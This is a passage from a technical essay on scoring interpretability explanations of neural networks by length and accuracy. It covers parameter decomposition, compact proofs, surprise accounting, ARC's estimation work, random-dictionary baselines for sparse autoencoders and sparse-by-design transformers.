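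Their own method, ASPD, uses a sparse autoencoder to decide which rank-one parts are active, and scored 57 to 68%. They also argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, since each latent has a direction it reads, a rule for when it is active, and a direction it writes. If so, the choice between decomposing weights and activations is less fundamental than it sounds. One difference is that VPD requires the parts to add up to the original weights, while ASPD only requires them to reproduce a matrix's outputs on real activations, as a transcoder does for an MLP.

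ASPD's dictionaries are long. Cao and colleagues trained 442,368 parts for all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. By the same arithmetic as before, these parts have 1.02 billion weights, 12 times as many as the matrices, not counting the autoencoder that switches the parts on. That ratio is close to the one for a cross-layer transcoder on the same network.

### What the VPD description adds up to

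The table gives the number of weights in each piece of the VPD description. All figures are calculated from the published dimensions and leave out constants.

| Item | Millions of weights | Multiple of the matrices |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 matrices | 28 | 1 |
| All 38,912 subcomponents | 121 | 4.3 |
| The 9,972 live subcomponents | 15 to 38 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| Network that predicts the importances | 539 | 19 |
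| The same network, predicting only for live subcomponents | 480 | 17 |

The range for live subcomponents is wide because each one has 1,536 weights in an attention matrix but 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The second layer's 386 live attention subcomponents and 462 live MLP subcomponents have 2.4 million weights in total, a third as many as the layer's matrices, but this layer has by far the fewest live subcomponents. If all 9,972 live subcomponents were divided between attention and MLPs in the same proportion, they would have about 28 million weights, the same as the matrices in all layers. With the lower count from the capacity sweep, they would have between 10 and 27 million, so the dictionary would be shorter than the matrices whatever the proportion.

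The subcomponents don't add up exactly to the matrices. The remainder has 28 million entries, but leaving them out changes the weights only about as much as rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.005. A receiver who accepts a small loss of accuracy doesn't need them.

Transcoders can also be compact on a model this small. If the narrower ones in the comparison have 4,096 latents per layer, a set for all four layers has 25 million weights, including the encoders, compared with 19 million in the MLPs they replace. VPD's live parts also cover the attention matrices, so VPD probably gives the shorter description for the amount of network it covers if the predictor is excluded, but its description is far longer than the transcoders' if the predictor is included.

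### Does the predictor belong to the explanation?

The network that predicts the importances is a transformer with eight layers, twice as many as the model it helps to explain. It has about eight times as many weights as that model, even counting the model's token tables. Storing it at 8 bits per weight takes 4.3 billion bits.

There are good reasons to leave the predictor out of the description length. Like an autoencoder's encoder, it helps only the sender. A receiver who has the text and the live subcomponents only needs to know which subcomponents to keep on each token, which would take about 1,440 bits per token if all were equally common. The important subcomponents can also be found without a predictor. When Bushnaq and colleagues studied single prompts, they optimised the importances directly for each prompt, which takes more computation but doesn't require running a large predictor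 on new text.

Someone who only wants to know what the model will predict doesn't need the importances. The predictions are more accurate with every subcomponent at full strength than with only the important ones, so using the 1,440 bits that encode the importances makes them worse. Those bits are meant to show a reader which parts to look at.

But running every subcomponent is just running the original network in a different notation. The decomposition is meant to show that about 205 parts are enough for any one token, and on new text someone has to work out which 205. Without a rule for choosing them, the dictionary is a list of parts with no account of when each one matters. That rule is often what we most want to know. In the earlier example, knowing that the neuron is active only if both its inputs are 1 explains more than knowing its weights.

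The predictor is also a poor substitute for a rule that people could understand. Its input is the activations entering all 24 matrices, so we have to run the original network before we can use it. Unlike the original model, it attends in both directions, so its prediction of which parts matter on one token can depend on later tokens. This is reasonable, because information on one token may matter only if the model retrieves it at a later token, but it means we can't always tell which parts are important until we have seen the rest of the text.

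SPD used much smaller predictors, giving each subcomponent its own network with only that subcomponent's activation as input. With 16 neurons each, such networks would have about half a million weights in total for all the live subcomponents. In 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues expected these networks to be too simple for most real models. ASPD compromises with an autoencoder whose encoder, for the Qwen matrix, has about 151 million weights, half as many as the rank-one parts. VPD's predictor, by comparison, has more than four times as many weights as all its subcomponents.

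Labels would be shorter still. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write labels of about eight words for 10,000 subcomponents. At six characters a word, these take about 4 million bits, a thousandth of the predictor's size. If people could use the labels to judge which subcomponents matter on new text, there would be no reason to count the predictor in the description length. The intruder test doesn't measure whether they can, because it only checks whether the texts that activate a part have something in common. Some labels are also wrong. For example, two subcomponents respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text, but their labels don't mention this.

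So it is reasonable to leave the predictor out of an explanation of a single prompt, but to include some rule for choosing parts in any explanation meant to work on new text. The predictor's 540 million weights are only an upper limit on the length of that rule. Bushnaq and colleagues made the predictor wide so that it could take in all the model's activations, and they report that they didn't investigate its depth as thoroughly as some other settings. A much smaller predictor might work almost as well.

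## Can length and accuracy be charged together in one formal score?

Surprise accounting combines length and accuracy into one score, measured in bits, but its standard worked example is a circuit with only 15 logic gates. Researchers have applied a related method, compact proofs, to trained networks. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy. A good explanation gives a high minimum and a proof that takes few steps to check, so the method produces two numbers rather than a single score.

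### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and, by calculation, 8,320 weights. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and the copies were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

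Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from the weights, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Since the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program. They measure its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy.

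A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is useless. At the other extreme, the brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but it takes about 141 trillion operations.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the network does the task. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold with each step up in size, almost regardless of which number comes last. It then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the network usually outputs the largest one. The order of the numbers has little effect on the result.

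These facts make most of the 16.8 million checks unnecessary. In the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10, each number adds a positive or negative amount to 50's lead over a given wrong answer, and 50 scores higher than that answer if the total is positive. If we ignore order, the total for this sequence is the average of the totals for 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10. So if both of those totals are positive, the original total is too.

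The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst possible order. There are about 87,000 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a smaller third number. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values at each position, here 64.

Subcubic proofs also use the finding that attention grows with the size of the number. The program sets a gap, say 5, and assumes the worst case for all numbers at least 5 below the largest, without checking them one by one. It counts a sequence as wrong if any other number is less than 5 below the largest. If the gap were always 5, at most (60/64)⁴, or 77%, of sequences could count as right, however good the network was. The actual proofs vary the gap from case to case.

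The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the operations and unexplained values rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest check of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

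The last column counts the values the program has to look up because the explanation doesn't determine them. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for every sequence. The subcubic proofs leave thousands of values unexplained, while the network has only 8,320 weights. By this measure, the explanation is far simpler than a table of the network's behaviour but not much simpler than the network itself.

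Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave lower guarantees, as they expected, because compressing a network further usually loses more detail. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation better. For one kind, how closely attention followed a single pattern accounted for 41% of the variance in the tightness of the guarantee. Tightness therefore partly reflects how faithful the explanation is.

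One of them is mathematical skill. Suppose a proof must bound the sum of y and −y, where y is between 0 and 63. The sum is always 0, but taking the worst case of each term separately gives −63. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the shared part from one term to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the subcubic guarantee dropped from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same number of operations. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or only that the proof uses it poorly.

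The strategies also worked on longer sequences. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is infeasible, while the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Small errors that might add up

The main obstacle was noise. The network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from these matrices, the remainder looked random. In the network they studied most closely, this remainder changed the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 with each step up in size, so the noise is about a quarter of a step and practically harmless.

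But confirming this directly means multiplying the matrices, which a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Without multiplying them, the proof has to allow for the errors lining up in the worst way. A bound based on the overall size of each matrix was 2,732, or about 390 steps, although the numbers are at most 63 steps apart. Gross and colleagues used a better method to reduce the bound to 5.67, less than one step. A version of that method that needs less computation, and never multiplies the matrices, gave 97, or about 14 steps. Switching to this version lowered the guarantee for this network from 64% to 29% when they also used the better method on another part of the network.

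Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious problem for deeper networks, where errors can grow from layer to layer.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The network that finds the largest number has no MLP, but MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in a GPT-2 layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a network whose MLP has 512 neurons. This network adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, like adding hours on a 59-hour clock.

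Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, and that the MLP turns an angle proportional to (a + b)/2 into one twice as large. However, they had only confirmed this by running the MLP on every input. Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons do it. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency k and has its own phase φ. It takes the ReLU of a wave with phase φ, then adds a wave with phase 2φ to the scores of the possible answers c. Together, the neurons at one frequency approximate an integral:

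$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron acts as one thin rectangle in the approximation of the area under the curve.

This explanation makes the check much shorter. Brute force runs 512 neurons on 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers, or about 1.8 million neuron evaluations. The new check uses the neurons' phases and weights to bound the difference between the sum and the integral. Its work grows only with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, 512 + 59.

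Yip and colleagues count an error bound as meaningful if it is below 100% of the integral's average size, which is a lenient standard. For 116 evenly spaced neurons, roughly the number implied by the spacing they measured at one frequency, their simplest bound is about 40%. The actual error would be far smaller, so worst-case assumptions make the bound from this proof much too loose as well.

The explanation led to a new finding about the network. The method of doubling angles fails for some pairs of numbers, and Yip and colleagues found that the network compensates by using additional frequencies twice as high. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, say that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

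A third case concerns networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that earlier explanations missed much of the networks' internal structure. Compact proofs supported its new explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation.

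*Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, including one found by another method. But someone has to devise a mathematical argument for each kind of explanation, which may take more work than finding the explanation.

### Counting coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, doesn't expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately.

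ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, so their conclusions can change when someone finds more structure. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC produced a heuristic version of the cubic proof whose estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were. Unlike the guarantees, these estimates can exceed the true accuracy.

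Surprise accounting is a way to score such explanations:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Surprise is −log₂ of a probability, measured in bits. The first term is the surprise of the patterns that the explanation points out, and the second is the surprise of the behaviour once we know those patterns.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half combines the inputs through seven AND and OR gates, the bottom half combines the same inputs through seven more, and a final gate joins the two halves. NOT gates invert some of the connections. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. The table gives the score as the explanation improves, with each row adding to the explanation in the row above.

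| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Outputs | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE and takes one bit to encode. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR reduces each output to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, one for each pair of connections, but only raises the probability of TRUE to 78%. The last seven bits, one for each of seven pairs of gates, complete the explanation. The bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, and so is the output.

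About one in 8.4 million random circuits of this shape would have all 23 coincidences. Here they were deliberate, because the circuit's designer made the bottom half by negating a random top half. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. For a neural network, the optimisation would include its training.

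The example also shows why a good explanation might be hard to find. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes only 15.08 bits from the outputs, so a search that added one pattern at a time would make almost no progress until the last step.

The score depends on which circuits count as possible. The final OR takes one bit because ARC assumes that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits. Choosing the set of possible circuits is an unresolved problem, much like choosing a code for hypotheses in MDL.

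Surprise accounting gives a sensible answer for memorised facts, because a lookup table counts as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. This fits the earlier argument that a complete explanation of a network has to include the facts it stores.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

By 2025 ARC had moved to a more concrete test, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC wants algorithms that use an explanation of the network to estimate the average at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time.

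The benefit could be large for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the disaster's probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation exists for every network. Given the computing time of N runs, the estimate should satisfy

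$$\big(\text{estimate}-\text{true average}\big)^2\le\frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N}$$

which is the expected squared error from N random samples. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for example, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005.

An explanation could pass this test by stating the true average. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network and averages the error over them. ARC also limits the explanation to a fixed multiple of the network's size. Within that limit, a shorter explanation doesn't score any better, so the test measures whether an explanation is useful but hardly whether it is simple. The explanation may be as long as the network and just as unreadable, since ARC intends it for an algorithm rather than a person.

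In 2025 ARC reported a solution for a geometric problem about random half-spaces, and an algorithm for MLPs with random weights. The algorithm starts with the means, variances and correlations of the inputs and calculates the same statistics for each layer in turn. With more compute, it can track correlations among more neurons at once. In a layer of 256 neurons, for example, a budget of 100,000 runs is enough for pairs, because 256² is about 66,000, but not for triples.

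ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this approach, which never runs the network, was more accurate than sampling for wide networks, in theory and in practice. ARC has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms.

We can learn little from these results about explanations of learned behaviour, because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. In this setting, the explanation is empty and the algorithm uses only the weights. In 2025, ARC reported only partial progress on a harder problem, a two-layer MLP whose second layer has been trained. The explanation for that network would contain statistics collected during training.

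The talk *Low probability estimation* describes a similar move towards simpler cases. Methods that used a network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but the team then turned to theoretical work on MLPs with random weights.

### How these scores differ from a two-part code

Surprise accounting has the same form as a two-part code, but it scores an explanation of the circuit's mechanism. A two-part code for the circuit's 256 outputs only has to compress them, and the shortest would be "always TRUE", which takes a few bits and leaves out the gates. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and counts the coincidences in its construction that are needed to account for the outputs.

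In compact proofs, length measures computation rather than the size of a message. "Run the network on every sequence" is a very short instruction, but it produces the longest proof. Measuring computation is a reasonable way to penalise explanations that are short to state but take a huge amount of computation to use.

A proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees are in different units. The cubic proof takes 34 million operations to guarantee 95.3% accuracy, and the subcubic proof takes 2 million to guarantee 70.2%. Without an exchange rate between operations and accuracy, we can't say which is better. Gross and colleagues plot the two quantities against each other rather than combining them.

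A compact proof also can't show that an explanation is shorter than the network. Yip and colleagues take the minimum number of operations to be proportional to the number of weights, because a check that depends on every weight has to read them all.

### Obstacles to scoring a language model

Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether compact proofs can scale to larger models. In their task, every sequence has a correct answer and all sequences are equally likely, neither of which is true of text. A proof could instead bound the average loss on a fixed collection of texts, but brute force would then mean running the model on those texts, as researchers already do to test it. To guarantee anything about other texts, someone would first have to define mathematically which texts are possible and how likely each one is.

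The unexplained parts are a more serious obstacle, because a proof has to assume they take the most damaging values. In Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial test of VPD, for example, removing only parts marked as unnecessary could make a language model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. A proof based on that decomposition would have to allow for at least this much damage, so its guarantee would be useless.

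Heuristic explanations avoid the worst case, but researchers still need a way to find them. ARC proposes to build the explanation while the network is being trained, because the training process may contain information that is hard to recover from the finished weights. It hopes this will take about as much computing time as the training itself, roughly doubling the total. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director calls the plan to find such explanations and use them to detect misaligned behaviour "an ambitious bet".

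## What should an explanation's complexity be compared with?

We should compare an explanation's complexity with that of simpler alternatives that might score just as well. These include trivial decompositions, the network's own neurons, dictionaries made partly of random numbers, and dictionaries for networks with random weights. If a sparse code takes 1,400 bits per token and a network with random weights allows an equally short and accurate code, its length reflects the text or the architecture rather than anything the network learned. Networks built to be sparse are also useful for comparison, because researchers know their parts in advance and can check whether a method finds them.

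### Two decompositions that explain nothing

The simplest decomposition treats the whole network as one part. It reproduces the network exactly with one active part per token, and removing unnecessary parts does no damage because there are none. With only one part, the index of the active part takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Bushnaq and colleagues use this case to explain why their method, VPD, also requires each part to be simple.

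Treating the whole network as one part gives the shortest description only if the weights inside an active part add no bits. In Bushnaq and colleagues' formula for grouping subcomponents, each active group adds the bits for its index plus α bits for each subcomponent in it. If each of their 9,972 live subcomponents forms its own group, and 205 are important on a token, the description takes 205 × (13.3 + α) bits, or about 2,720 + 205α. Putting all of them in one group takes 9,972α bits, which is more whenever α is above 0.28.

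During training, VPD rules out the one-part network by allowing only rank-one pieces. This limit isn't enough by itself, because singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces that add up to it exactly. For the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, it would give at most 24 × 768 = 18,432 pieces. But it does nothing to reduce how many pieces are needed on each token. If every piece were used on every token, the number in use would be up to about 90 times VPD's 205, so the minimality loss excludes this solution.

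The second trivial decomposition is a lookup table. It has one part for each input, which gives the network's output on that input and is marked as important only for that input. Another part, never marked as important, makes all the parts sum to the original weights. The table reproduces every training output with one active part per input, but nobody has to look inside the network to build it.

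The losses that exclude the one-part network favour the lookup table. A part that is important only once adds log₂(1 + 1) = 1 to the frequency loss, the least a part in use can add. Including the dictionary in the description length would exclude the table, as it excludes the one-hot code, because every new input needs a new part. VPD excludes the table with the test that removes unnecessary parts in any combination.

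A made-up network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 2 shows how the test works. For the inputs 1 and 3, the lookup table splits this weight into part A (2), part B (2) and a remainder (−2). On input 1, part A alone gives the correct output, 2. But if B stays on as well, the output is 4, and if the remainder stays on instead of B, the output is 0. The table fails because B and the remainder change the output on an input where they were supposedly unnecessary. A single part with a weight of 2, important on both inputs, passes.

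The test also lets researchers combine explanations. If the parts for each of two texts pass the test, the network still gives the right output on both texts when both sets of parts are on. To decide how much robustness this needs, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking at which removals researchers would realistically make when studying or editing a network.

### Neurons need no dictionary

An explanation in terms of neurons adds no weights to the network, so a reader who has the network needs only a list of neurons. The reader would also need the dictionary to use a list of latents. Researchers have nevertheless avoided neurons because neurons seem too entangled, which should make them hard to label and the list of neurons in any circuit very long.

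In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the second part of this argument. They report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. They also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

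Arora and colleagues find these circuits with gradient-based attribution, which estimates a neuron's effect on the output from how steeply the output changes with the neuron's activation. This is much faster than removing neurons one at a time, but it can be inaccurate. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients underestimate effects that pass through an attention head whose attention is almost entirely on one token. So it matters that Arora and colleagues also changed the neurons and observed the result.

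Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, so one neuron's index takes 17.9 bits and a list of 100 takes about 1,800. With 16,384 latents at each of the 26 layers, one latent's index takes 18.7 bits. The two lists are therefore about equally long for circuits of the same size, but the latents also need dictionaries with about 2 billion weights in total. If the circuits are about the same size, neurons give a much shorter description, and the dictionaries' extra length needs some other justification.

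Comparing the sizes of latent and neuron circuits takes care. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gets its latent circuits for Gemma 2 2B from autoencoders inserted after each layer, with their errors added back and held fixed. Neurons don't need this correction, so an equally small neuron circuit is more impressive. Percentages would also be misleading, because only latents that respond differently to the original prompt and an altered one can get a score, about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. A circuit of 100 latents would be 0.3 to 0.9% of those, but 100 neurons would be only 0.04% of all the neurons.

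A short list of neurons doesn't make each neuron easy to understand. A neuron can have a clear role in subject-verb agreement and do something unrelated in other texts. Latents seem better for rare and specific concepts, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with two-word phrases. The neuron baseline weakens the claim that dictionaries are necessary for finding small circuits, but it doesn't show that neurons are good units for describing everything a network does.

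### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary can only reveal what a network has learned if it differs from a dictionary for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the following versions of each model:

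- the trained model
- the same model at the start of training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, matrix by matrix
- the same randomised model, but with the trained tables that convert between tokens and activations
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token, so that the text carries no consistent information

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used that description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in examples. The scores for the trained and randomised models were often similar, while the scores for the model with random inputs were close to chance. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the largest. Reconstruction error was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models.

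Description length wouldn't have separated the versions of the model either. If the largest model's residual stream has 4,096 entries, its autoencoders had 262,144 latents, of which 32 were active on each token. At 18 bits for each active latent's index and 7 for its strength, describing the active latents takes 32 × 25 = 800 bits per token for every version. Only the error can differ between versions, and it did not differ much.

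One explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word or concept is rare, and a random network preserves this. Suppose an input x equals Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero features and D turns them into activations. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has new directions but the same z, so the sparse code is as short as before. In toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

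Latents in the randomised models did differ from those in the trained models in how many kinds of token activated them, which Heap and colleagues measured as an entropy. A latent active only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that latents in later layers were more abstract. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, because most latents responded to one token or a few.

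Loss recovered, the usual measure, can't be used in this comparison because a random network predicts badly with or without an autoencoder. There is also contrary evidence from *Towards Monosemanticity*, where automated scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Researchers studying chess models found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are. If so, the random network is a stronger baseline for language than for chess.

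Their evidence is against using average interpretability scores as proof that autoencoders learn something from trained networks. They don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing, and the entropy result suggests that a better measure could tell the networks apart.

### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with synthetic activations made from known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 closely. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as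 in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

They then trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B and two layers of Gemma 2 2B, along with three partly random versions. The first has a random decoder that is frozen during training, so each latent keeps a random direction. The second has a random encoder, the part that largely determines what activates each latent. The third has a trainable decoder, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

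The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents, here at 160. In the detection test, a simple classifier uses a single latent to recognise a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, to change the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language. The last column gives the number of bits the reconstruction removes from the 2,304 activations, calculated under the same assumptions as the earlier GPT-2 figure.

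| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection | Editing | Bits saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 3,180 |
| Decoder kept near random | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 | 2,550 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1,400 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1,070 |

All four dictionaries have 73,728 latents, so listing 160 of them takes about 3,710 bits by the rough formula, which is more than any dictionary saves. Leaving out the order of the latents reduces the list to about 2,760 bits. With this code, only the fully trained dictionary makes the description shorter than a plain list of activations, by about 410 bits per token. That saving would take 3.3 million tokens to offset the bits needed to describe the decoder. Total description length can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one, at least under these assumptions, even if other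 scores are close.

Automated labels separated the fully trained dictionary from the one kept near random much less well. The labels predicted which texts activated a latent with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the near-random one. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

In Korznikov and colleagues' statistical tests, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20, although they describe the baselines as matching the trained autoencoders. They trained each version with only three random seeds, so a difference that wasn't significant may still be real.

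The near-random decoder is also not entirely random, because its directions can move towards features during training. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so a vector can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 typically expected by chance. With the stricter limit of 0.95 that Korznikov and colleagues also tested, the similarity with the feature could reach 0.31. They calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any starting direction, but a decoder direction can be useful even if the feature is further away than that. This baseline therefore shows that decoder directions can be quite imprecise without doing much harm, but not that random directions are good enough.

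The completely random decoder is a better control, but its encoder is still trained. The detection test depends on what makes a latent active, so it isn't surprising that such a dictionary can detect concepts. The editing test also depends on the decoder, and the random decoder did clearly worse on it in this layer.

In other layers, the editing test hardly distinguished trained dictionaries from partly random ones. On Llama, one partly random dictionary explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained one. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. A random baseline is useful here because it shows what a dictionary can score without explaining any of the variance.

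These experiments also include something close to a principal-components control. The random decoder explained 43% of the variance when its directions were drawn uniformly, and 57% when they followed the correlations in the activations, which principal components also use. Correlations alone therefore account for part of a dictionary's performance. A full comparison would require calculating the length of a principal-components code at the same error.

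Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict on autoencoders. Even when classifiers used five latents instead of one, the trained dictionaries had an advantage of only 3 to 8% over the best random version, which weakens the objection that latents are meaningful only in groups. In any case, researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, so individual latents need to mean something.

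### Networks that are sparse by design

Researchers can also train a new network to have simple parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models in which the vast majority of weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers remove as much of the model as they can without losing its ability to do the task. They argue that these circuits consist of the network's own weights, whereas circuits made from dictionaries may partly reflect the dictionary.

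A network whose weights are mostly zero also has a short description. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, each non-zero weight takes 11.4 bits to locate and 8 bits for its value, or 19.4 bits in total. A network with a billion weights, of which a million are non-zero, then takes 19.4 million bits, about as much as an ordinary network with 2.4 million weights at 8 bits each. The description needs no separate dictionary or error term.

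*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making a network's weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability, so comparisons need to use networks with matching losses. In a forum post, *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers concede that such models are extremely expensive to train and run, and unlikely ever to replace frontier models. They share preliminary work on using sparse models to explain an existing dense one, but they mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

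In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. Researchers assume this form when they use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to describe ordinary networks.

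The sparse model's neurons are much easier to label than those of an ordinary model. A language model described 100 neurons and used the descriptions to judge which texts activated them. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss, and 67% for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement therefore comes mainly from limiting how many neurons are active, not from having more neurons.

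However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with the same loss, which works out to 21 million MLP weights instead of 2.6 million. So making the units readable required a larger network, even without reconstruction error or a separate training target. Some of a dictionary's size may be necessary if its parts have to be sparse.

The sparse model also has small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability with all other neurons set to zero. Removing those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% standard, and the median was 12. These counts leave out the attention layers, which stay in place, so they don't measure the complexity of the whole computation.

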